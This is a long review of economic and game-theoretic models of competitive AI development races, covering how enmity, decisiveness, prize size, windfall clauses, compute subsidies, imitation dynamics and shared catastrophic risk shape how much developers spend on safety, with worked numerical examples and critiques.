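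A less decisive race is usually safer, because cutting safety does less to improve a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness, m, also affects whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the states' scores are close, so the value of a small cut in safety depends heavily on m, and both states become more careful as m falls. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly. In an example with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge above m = 6 and safer below it. These values are close to the boundary where the two are equally risky in a perfectly decisive race, for which the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5 per cent in both cases. Ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness.

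Emery-Xu and colleagues compare these results with historical cases. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the Manhattan Project went ahead despite Edward Teller's fear that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the idea that decisiveness makes states less careful, but enmity had also risen because the United States had entered the war.

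They also use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of private knowledge. The Soviet Union exaggerated its strength, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built up quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. This shows a country speeding up because it wrongly thought it was losing. It is weaker evidence about accidents because the figures cover missiles, not precautions.

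### Whose carelessness causes the disaster?

A losing team may also have tested or released something dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, the race is perfectly decisive, and e = μ = 1. Each state then chooses s = 1/2 if only the winner's safety counts, but s = 1/4 if both count equally, which raises the risk from 50 to 75 per cent. With equal weights, a state that cuts its own safety and then wins faces only half of the added danger, because the other half of overall safety depends on its rival.

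In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but if any player goes past an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the least careful player. A more careful player gives up strength without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restraint too. In equilibrium all the players choose the same level, even if some care much less about winning than others, and the player that most wants to win determines which levels can last.

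Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium in this model, because no player can reduce the danger alone. Better equilibria can also exist, but they disappear if the competition is decisive enough, no matter how small the prize is compared with the catastrophe.

Polborn also reaches a different conclusion about the number of rivals. He argues that two is the worst case, because slightly loosening restraint is less likely to change who wins in a larger field. But by his own condition for an equilibrium, two rivals are worse than three only if winning is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe, and if it is worth more, three are worse.

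### Promising to share the winnings

Enmity depends partly on how much a team loses by being beaten, and rivals could agree to reduce that loss before the race ends. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI firms promise to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. The winner keeps less and the other firms lose less by being beaten, which effectively lowers enmity.

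How much the clause helps depends on how much the firms value the causes it funds. Bova and colleagues measure this with a "donation enmity", which is 0 if a firm values the donation as much as its own profit and 1 if it finds the donation as bad as a disaster. In one example, two firms with e = 0.5 and μ = 2 will know each other's capabilities during the race. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23 per cent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge half of the winnings to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and the risk falls to 13 per cent. If they pledge everything, neither has any reason to race, the risk is zero and each firm's expected payoff is 0.8. In this example, the full pledge leaves firms better off than having no clause as long as the donation enmity is below about 0.42.

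The benefit is largest in the most dangerous races, where firms have the most to gain from safety. The clause takes effect only once every firm has signed, so no firm can stay out while the others make the race safer.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with transformative AI might become powerful enough to ignore its promise. They are more confident that firms would not want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but under their formulas the leader in the example above would sometimes gain by withdrawing. With a full pledge and a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader gets 0.8. If its lead is more than 0.4, it could get more than that without the clause, because it could win while taking a great deal of care. With two firms and μ = 2, the lead is that large 64 per cent of the time. A smaller pledge might keep such a leader in, and Bova and colleagues suggest renegotiation as a possible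 extension.

### Should computing power be cheap?

In all these models, a team receives its capability for free. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead have each developer buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, including the losers, and a disaster harms every developer.

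Whether cheaper compute makes the race safer depends on how safety changes when a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance. In Jensen and colleagues' model, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with the compute used for each, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Doubling both amounts of compute multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ).

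Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance. If θ is 0.5, doubling all the compute raises the odds to about 4.8 to 1. If θ is 1.5, it lowers them to about 3.4 to 1, because the danger grows faster than the extra safety work can offset. For identical developers, a higher compute price therefore makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

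A small subsidy for one developer can be harmful, while a large one can be helpful. If the subsidy is large enough, the other developers cannot compete, so the favoured one can spend its cheap compute on safety. This assumes the prize has a fixed size. If a developer also values a more capable system for its own sake, it may keep spending on performance even after its rivals are no longer a threat.

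Jensen and colleagues find that a government subsidy for the most careful developer can backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. If the careful developer is the one that thinks disasters would be worse, subsidising the less careful one is often better. The less careful developer then feels less pressure, and the careful one does not cut its safety as much in response. If the developers instead disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, subsidising the one that thinks it is harder is more reliable, but only if they disagree a lot and only the winner can cause a disaster.

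Jensen and colleagues found these results by using a computer to search for equilibria at many combinations of values, and did not prove them in general. We would need to measure α, β and θ for the most advanced systems to know which of the policies applies.

### Racing for something not worth having

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, somebody always builds the AI, so the teams never compare winning the race with a world without one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that they may race even if the arrival of AGI would have a negative expected value for them.

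Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm, a disaster costs every firm 300, and any AGI has a 30 per cent chance of causing one. A firm that builds AGI can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so it would rather that nobody built it. But if its rivals are going to build AGI anyway, the firm has an expected loss of 90 if it stays out and 76 if it enters with a one-in-five chance of winning. Dziuda gives the same reason in an article by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), saying that firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

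According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms cut safety to finish first when the number of firms is above a critical level. Below that level, AGI has a positive expected value for them. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical level, but less dangerous below it, where firms can use the extra resources for safety work. A limit on compute would therefore delay AGI but could make a concentrated industry more dangerous.

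In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), competition may lead a firm to release its system too early because it wants a first-mover advantage, but it may also lead the firm to hold back so it can learn from its rivals' experiments.

In their 2026 model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes make everyone better off by committing to slower, safer development, because its rivals then slow down as well. The same promise would fail in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a leader that promised to raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.5 would lose to a rival whose safety was just under 0.3, and the risk of disaster would rise from 60 to about 70 per cent. In the 2026 model, a slower firm is less likely to finish first, but it is not certain to lose.

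## How do safety choices change over a race of many steps?

Developers make a single safety choice in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two developers race over many rounds and each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. SAFE costs c and moves a developer one step toward a finish line W steps away. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is more than 1, so a developer that always plays UNSAFE finishes in W/s rounds.

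In each round, the two developers also divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a much larger prize B, which they split if they arrive together. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the values that Han and colleagues use most often, a round pays a developer the following amounts before the prize:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
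| Developer plays UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

The payoff from UNSAFE is 1.4 higher than the payoff from SAFE, whatever the rival does. The model can also include a chance in each round that users find out about unsafe work. A developer that is found out earns nothing in that round, and a rival that chose SAFE takes the whole market.

In this model, a developer that plays UNSAFE in every round has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that plays UNSAFE in half the rounds has half that probability. Its rival loses nothing from the setback.

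Han and colleagues compare developers by their average earnings per round. Suppose that B = 10,000, W = 100 and p_r = 0.6, and that users never find out which developers play UNSAFE. A careful developer always plays SAFE and a careless one always plays UNSAFE.

| Average per round | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | B/(2W) + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless developer | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + 2.4) = 61 | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + 2) = 30.8 |

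A developer earns more by being careless, whether its rival is careful or careless, even with a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. But each developer earns 51 if both are careful and only 30.8 if both are careless.

### Copying whoever earns more

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which follows a population of players who copy each other, rather than assuming that players are perfectly rational. In their simulations, 100 developers race in pairs. Now and then, one developer compares its earnings with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. At β = 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more 73 per cent of the time. Developers also occasionally switch at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

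Developers in the model rarely switch behavior at random, so nearly all of them behave the same way most of the time. In a large population, careful behavior is harder to displace than careless behavior if careful developers earn more than careless ones against an even mix of the two.

When the finish line is close, the prize is so large that we can ignore the market earnings. A careful developer gets B/(2W) from a careful rival and nothing from a careless one. A careless developer gets (1 − p_r)sB/W from a careful rival and half as much from a careless one. Care therefore spreads if

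B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W)

which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). The developers as a group earn more by all being careful if B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), or p_r > 1 − 1/s.

At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 78 and 33 per cent. If the risk is above 78 per cent, developers become careful without a regulator. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all earn more by being careful, but carelessness spreads, so Han and colleagues recommend enforcing safety. Below 33 per cent, they find that carelessness spreads and earns the developers more, so enforcement would reduce welfare. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent because a single careless developer can take the prize from all the careful ones, while the lower threshold stays at 33 per cent.

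The lower threshold depends on averaging earnings per round. Two careless developers share the same prize as two careful ones but get it sooner, so their average is higher. Averaging makes sense if developers can use the time they save just as profitably. If we add up total earnings instead, two careful developers do better than two careless ones at any level of risk when only the prize matters, and carelessness spreads whenever the risk is below 67 per cent, however fast careless development is.

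Imitation also fits repeated competition better than a single race. Firms that compete for one product after another can see which habits worked, but a race to AGI would presumably happen only once.

### A distant finish line

If the finish line is a million steps away, the prize adds only 0.005 per round to what each of two careful developers earns, so market earnings determine which strategy does better. If users never find out about unsafe work, developers as a group do better by being careful when the risk is above 50 per cent, but consistently careful developers displace careless ones only when it is above 64 per cent.

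Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which plays SAFE in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. In a short race this is no better than always playing SAFE, because a careless rival keeps the lead it gained in the first round. In a long race, conditional developers displace careless ones once the risk exceeds just 25 per cent. The threshold is this low partly because the model does not reduce a loser's payoff for the risks it took. A conditional developer facing a careless rival plays UNSAFE from the second round on, but it loses the race and so avoids that reduction. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50 per cent, which is also the level at which care starts to benefit the group.

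Detection can still make developers so careful that they earn less. Suppose that users find out about unsafe work half the time and the risk is 20 per cent. Each developer then earns an average of 1.2 per round if everyone is careless and 1 if everyone is careful, but care spreads because a careful developer takes the whole market whenever its rival is found out. Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring and more risk-taking in such cases. In their model, a regulator should restrain developers in the middle range of risk when the finish line is close but may need to encourage them to take risks when it is distant.

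The case for encouraging risk in a long race depends on two assumptions. The first is that welfare is the developers' average earnings, which leaves out everyone else. The second is that the total risk is the same however long the race is, so a million careless rounds are no more dangerous than a hundred. If each careless round instead had a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the risk would be about 10 per cent after 100 rounds, 63 per cent after 1,000 and almost 100 per cent after a million.

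Han and colleagues also test a version in which a careless developer's disaster destroys some or all of its careful rival's earnings. In a short race this changes very little, because a careful developer that loses to a careless one has earned almost nothing that a disaster could destroy. In a long race it makes carelessness spread more easily, because a careful developer still pays for safety every round but is no longer protected from its rival's mistakes. If the disaster destroys all of the rival's earnings and carelessness is never detected, consistently careful developers displace careless ones only when the risk of disaster is above 74 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when the disaster harms only the careless developer.

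In this version, the group still does better with care when the risk exceeds 50 per cent, but only because the payoffs of two careless developers do not change. If either could cause a disaster that hit both, and their risks were independent, both would escape with probability (1 − p_r)², and the group would do better with care when the risk exceeded 29 per cent.

### Developers with many rivals

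In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on a network, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. A disaster still harms only the developer that causes it. When every developer has four neighbours on a grid, the results hardly change. In a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, careless play becomes much less common. In short races, a regulator still has to enforce safety, but over a narrower range of risk.

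The payoffs for the 100-step race may explain why hubs matter. A careful hub with 40 careful neighbours earns 40 × 51 = 2,040 per round. A careless developer with four links earns at most 4 × 61 = 244, so it is likely to copy the hub. A careless hub earns more at first, but only 40 × 30.8 = 1,232 once its neighbours copy it.

If we divide each developer's earnings by its number of links, the careful hub earns 51 and the careless small developer earns 61, so the hub is no longer worth copying. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that the benefit of the network mostly vanishes after this adjustment. The result therefore depends on a well-connected developer winning many separate prizes. That assumption is reasonable for a firm that competes in several markets, but a single race to AGI would have only one prize.

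Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some developers permanently careful, starting with the best connected. In short races, doing this to a few developers greatly reduces carelessness in cases where care is better for the group. In long races, making only the best-connected developer permanently careful is usually enough to make the whole population careful, even when the developers would earn more by taking risks.

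### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

None of these simulated developers pays attention to who is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies in a similar race online, with s = 1.5 and the per-round payoffs in the first table above. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

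Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which was private and cost them everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of the player's moves that had been UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants could see both players' progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

Two players who always chose SAFE could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose UNSAFE could expect 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 when it was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They chose UNSAFE 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in both other groups.

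Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. People took about as many risks at 90 per cent as at 60 (d = −0.03, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread between individuals). Their attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict how often they chose UNSAFE. The 10 per cent group, added later, took more risks than the other two, with d of about 0.34 and 0.32.

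The findings about the rival's behaviour and falling behind are exploratory. Participants were more likely to choose UNSAFE after their rival had done so. For a player who had just chosen SAFE in a fairly level race, and who would otherwise choose UNSAFE half the time, a rival's UNSAFE choice raises the estimated probability of choosing UNSAFE to about 65 per cent. In the preregistered analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the probability rises to only 57 per cent, and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

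The effect of being ahead depends on what the players had just done. In the fullest analysis, a lead of one more step changes the odds of choosing UNSAFE as follows:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of UNSAFE per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose SAFE | 26% lower |
| Player chose SAFE, rival chose UNSAFE | 8% lower |
| Player chose UNSAFE, rival chose SAFE | 19% higher |
| Both players chose UNSAFE | 23% higher |

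When both players had just chosen SAFE, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing UNSAFE in a level race would have a 43 per cent chance if one step ahead and a 57 per cent chance if one step behind. That effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices (p = 0.113). After an UNSAFE move, which was the more common choice, the estimated effect is reversed. The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

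The rules may also explain some of the effect, even if players don't fear losing. UNSAFE always gives 1.4 points more per round, and the setback cannot affect a player who loses, so a player too far behind to catch up has no reason to choose SAFE. A laboratory would still have a reason to be careful if an accident could harm it whether or not it won.

The experiment shows that people playing for a few pounds often respond to a rival's recklessness by being reckless themselves, even if they don't especially like risk. Every participant faced one rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much competition contributed to the risk-taking. It also provides little evidence about how companies or governments would behave if a disaster could harm people outside the race.

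### When the disaster hits everyone

Other models are about when a player should deploy a dangerous technology that is already within reach. Fernández Domingos and Han cite *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a study of international technology races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, among the work on how competition can encourage risky deployment. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that the size of a disaster that would hit everyone does not affect the decision to deploy first.

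Suppose that the winner takes everything. AGI is worth V to the player who deploys it, deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, each player loses D. Tan compares the player who deploys, the leader, with the one who does not, the follower:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I. If V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 200, the leader expects −60 and the follower −100. Raising D to 2,000 changes these payoffs to −960 and −1,000, so leading is still better by 40.

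A player with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain. At D = 200, it would wait until V reached 220, but a player that expected its rival to deploy would deploy too as soon as V passed 20. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At D = 2,000, the region extends from 20 to 2,020, so a worse disaster makes it larger. He concludes that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs.

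The algebra is correct, but both payoffs assume that somebody deploys now. If neither player deploys, both get 0 today, which is better than −60. Suppose a player thinks its rival will deploy now with probability q, and that a coin toss decides who leads if both deploy. At D = 200, deploying is worth −80 if the rival deploys and −60 if it does not, while waiting is worth −100 if the rival deploys and 0 if it does not. Deploying is then better only if q is above 75 per cent. At D = 2,000, q has to be above 98 per cent, so a larger disaster does deter a player who is unsure what its rival will do.

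Waiting can also make deployment safer. In Tan's model, the probability that the AI is safe after τ years of research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1, the probability is about 50 per cent after seven years and 55 per cent after eight. But the model calculates the leader's and follower's payoffs at the same date, so this learning doesn't affect the comparison between them. It can matter if a player knows after seven years that its rival will deploy a year later. At D = 200, deploying today is worth about −59 and following a year later is worth −90, so the player should deploy. At D = 2,000, the values are −953 and −899, so the player should let its rival deploy a safer AI first. The two choices are equally good when D is about 850.

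Rather than wait the whole year, the player could deploy one day before its rival and give up almost no safety. The rival would expect this and plan to deploy a day earlier still, and so on back to the present. This reasoning, common in models of preemption, can restore Tan's conclusion if both players are sure that somebody will eventually deploy and can act immediately. It is less convincing if deployment takes months of visible preparation or if the players doubt each other's plans.

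Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war makes each side less willing to strike first. A nuclear war would also harm both sides, so the results differ mainly because he assumes that a nuclear power that waits will keep the peace, while a player that waits in the AGI race will see its rival deploy. He also discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster is larger than the first mover's advantage. Tan says their result differs from his because their players have not started racing yet, whereas in his model the rival's acceleration is already the default.

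His own discussion of monitoring supports the idea that expectations matter. If reliable inspections showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could wait until deployment was worthwhile without worrying about being beaten. But near the end of the race, inspections could show a lagging player that its rival was almost ready, and the lagging player might rush out an unsafe system first.

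If the players disagree about safety, the size of the disaster, D, no longer cancels. A larger disaster makes racing more attractive to a player that trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose a player believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. Deploying first is better than following by 70 when D = 200 and by 250 when D = 2,000. The player most afraid of a disaster may therefore be the most eager to deploy first, if it expects its rival to deploy otherwise.

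Tan proposes adding a private loss to the shared one by making the leader pay a penalty if its AI causes a disaster. A penalty of 2D, or 400 in the example with D = 200, makes the leader wait as long as it would if it counted both players' losses. But an existential disaster might leave nobody to collect, so he proposes that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. At π = 0.5, a certain forfeit would need to be only 200 to have the same effect, since the developer would pay it every time instead of half the time. Tan acknowledges that no company or government could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller penalty still helps, because a penalty of 50 after a disaster raises the value at which the leader deploys from 20 to 70.

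## How does racing depend on how much the winner takes?

Tan assumes that the first player to deploy takes everything. In many markets, though, the firm that comes second keeps some of its customers, and the firm that comes first can lose its own. A modeller can make a race less winner-take-all in two ways. One is to shrink the prize relative to what every competitor keeps anyway, which is roughly what lower enmity does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The other is to make arriving early less decisive for who gets the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies both among AI labs that share the risk of a catastrophe.

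In Gan's model, a lab's capability runs from 0, where its AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where its AI surpasses the top human experts in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months regardless of its choices. The lab chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest is used to serve customers. A lab that uses 50 per cent for capability research gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Progress accelerates as its AI improves, so the lab is only halfway after about 15 months.

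The danger comes partly from using a capable model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. It rises with capability, and at full speed three quarters of it falls in the last three months. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A slower lab knows more when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there. With Gan's numbers the extra knowledge matters more, so slowing down is safer. If safety research taught the labs nothing, slowing down would only add to the danger, and nobody in the model would have a reason to do it.

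### The price of a month's delay

Gan adds up the hazard rate over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 per cent. The value of a month, V, is how much H falls if the labs arrive a month later. If V is 1 per cent (0.01), the extra month raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1 per cent in relative terms, for example from 25 to 25.25 per cent.

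Suppose there are three labs. Each keeps a business worth 1 whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize worth 3. A lab with a one-in-three chance of winning has an expected payoff of 2 if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing.

A contest function sets each lab's chance of winning the prize based on arrival dates. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates. At κ = 0 every lab has the same chance, and at a very high κ the first to arrive almost always wins. With Gan's value of 0.075, a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55 per cent chance of the prize.

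Suppose that one lab arrives a month later than its rivals. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the delay alone reduces the lab's expected payoff by 0.25 per cent. Its chance of winning also falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent. With a prize of 3, that reduces its expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of the original 2. The total loss is 2.75 per cent.

Each lab causes a third of the danger, so if a month's delay by all three would lower H by V, a month's delay by one lab lowers it by V/3. The lab accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, which means that V has to be at least 8.25 per cent. For N labs and a monthly discount rate r, the condition is

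V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize as a fraction of everything the labs have at stake. Here π is 0.5, because the prize is 3 out of a total of 6. The second term, which is the contest's part of the hurdle, comes to 7.5 per cent. The first is 0.75 per cent, and Gan divides it in two. The lab's own impatience accounts for 0.25. The other 0.50 is there because the delay also protects the two rivals, and the lab does not count their benefit. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The total is 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 = 8.25, which Gan rounds to 8.3 per cent a month.

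If a common rule delays all three labs by a month, no lab's chance of winning changes, H falls by the full V, and each lab loses only 0.25 per cent. The condition then becomes V ≥ r, which requires a V 33 times smaller.

The value of a month falls as the labs slow down, because there is less danger left to remove. At 50 per cent research, a month is worth 8.3 per cent, so racing labs have no reason to go any slower. Under the common rule, they keep slowing until a month is worth 0.25 per cent.

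| Three labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Months from 0 to 1 | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Race with the prize as a lottery (κ = 0) | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Race with a contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Race with κ = 0.075 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race with a contest twice as decisive | 15.8 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

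None of these races is winner-take-all. In the main case, a lab that arrives a year late still has a business and often wins the prize as well. Even so, the labs race at a speed that leaves them a one-in-four chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Doubling κ makes the contest more decisive and raises research to 95 per cent of compute. That is all the compute that safety leaves, so an even more decisive contest could not make the labs any faster.

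Halving κ cuts research from 50 to 8 per cent of compute but delays the labs by only 11 months. One reason is that research has diminishing returns, so a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. The other is that a slower lab does more of its work later, when compute is more plentiful. After 69 months, a lab has almost 3,000 times the compute it started with, so 0.06 per cent of it is enough to reach the end.

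Reducing the prize has the same effect as making the contest less decisive, because the hurdle depends only on the product of κ and π. If the prize were worth 1 instead of 3, π would fall to 0.25 and the risk would again be 49 per cent.

The hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 per cent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Research rises from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. For these figures, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds danger of its own, the labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples with up to five labs.

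The common rule is the one that is best for the labs as a group. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so a government might want an even slower pace. It also assumes that the labs can take as long as they like. If the rule can delay them by at most 12 months, the lowest risk they can reach is 47 per cent.

### How much of the risk does the contest cause?

Racing carries a 75 per cent risk, compared with 6 per cent under the common rule. The contest and the hazard externality create this 69-point gap. Gan measures the effect of each by removing it from the model, and the results depend on which is removed first.

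| | Labs compete for the prize | The prize is a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | Hurdle 8.25%, risk 75% | Hurdle 0.75%, risk 12% |
| Each lab counts all of the danger it adds | Hurdle 2.75%, risk 33% | Hurdle 0.25%, risk 6% |

If we remove the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If we first make each lab count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that closes 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap.

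The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Counting only a third of the danger triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize, so it makes little sense to ask which force caused the race. The table is more useful for comparing remedies. A policy that removed only the contest would leave a 12 per cent risk, while one that made each lab pay for the danger it adds would leave 33 per cent.

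### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three labs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group wrote that it was highly uncertain about these quantities and gave them "for the sake of example". It also suggested the risk would fall to around 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan sets how much safety research helps by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to that level, though the group did not tie the figure to a pause of that length.

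The sensitivity of the contest, κ, is not estimated from data either. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50 per cent of their compute on capability research and solves for the κ that makes this a Nash equilibrium. At that speed the value of a month is 8.3 per cent. Impatience and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of this, so the contest must account for the rest. Labs that could make themselves much safer by waiting a month but don't must have a strong reason to hurry. The conclusion that the contest is most of the hurdle therefore follows almost directly from the assumed speed and danger of the race.

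These results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the value of a month in a race at 50 per cent research is only 1.7 per cent, and a much weaker contest explains the same race. By Gan's formula, κ falls from 0.075 to about 0.01, and a year's lead would raise a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to only 36 per cent. Removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the labs would spend more than half their compute on research even if a lottery decided the prize, so no value of κ fits.

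Gan also varied the other inputs one at a time. Removing the contest as the first step closed between 69 and 96 per cent of the gap every time, so the finding that a weaker contest would slow these labs is fairly robust. Estimating how much of a real race is due to the contest would first require measuring what a lead is worth. Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario.

The labs in the model also choose a speed once and never react to a rival's progress. A lab that falls far behind cannot give up, as laggards do in the step race, so the leader cannot respond by easing off. The labs also don't count what they earn from customers along the way.

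### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

If every lab publishes its capabilities discoveries immediately, all the labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so chance decides which one wins the prize. The hazard externality also disappears. If one of three labs does more research, it speeds up all three by a third as much as if they had all done more, and it adds a third as much danger. Each lab therefore weighs speed against danger in the same proportion as under the common rule, and Gan finds that research falls to the common-rule level of 0.06 per cent.

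This works fully only if labs publish everything immediately. If they published three months late, a lab could be three months ahead, which would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.25 at κ = 0.075. Keeping research private would also give a lab a reason to hurry. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the published findings.

The AI Futures Project recommended publishing all AI research as part of an international agreement. It considers this less desirable for the United States alone, but its view depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the findings anyway. Within the United States, it proposes that each company spend a minimum share of its compute, perhaps 25 per cent, on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Companies would then have less reason to pass off capability research as safety work, because they would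 pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

If one of Gan's three labs slows down without waiting for the others, cutting its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow down from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction in risk is only 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. We calculate from Gan's formulas that the careful lab would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop to about 1 per cent. Allowing for risk and delay, its expected payoff would fall from 0.48 to 0.38, while each rival's would rise to 1.01. If all three labs slowed down together, each would expect about 1.59.

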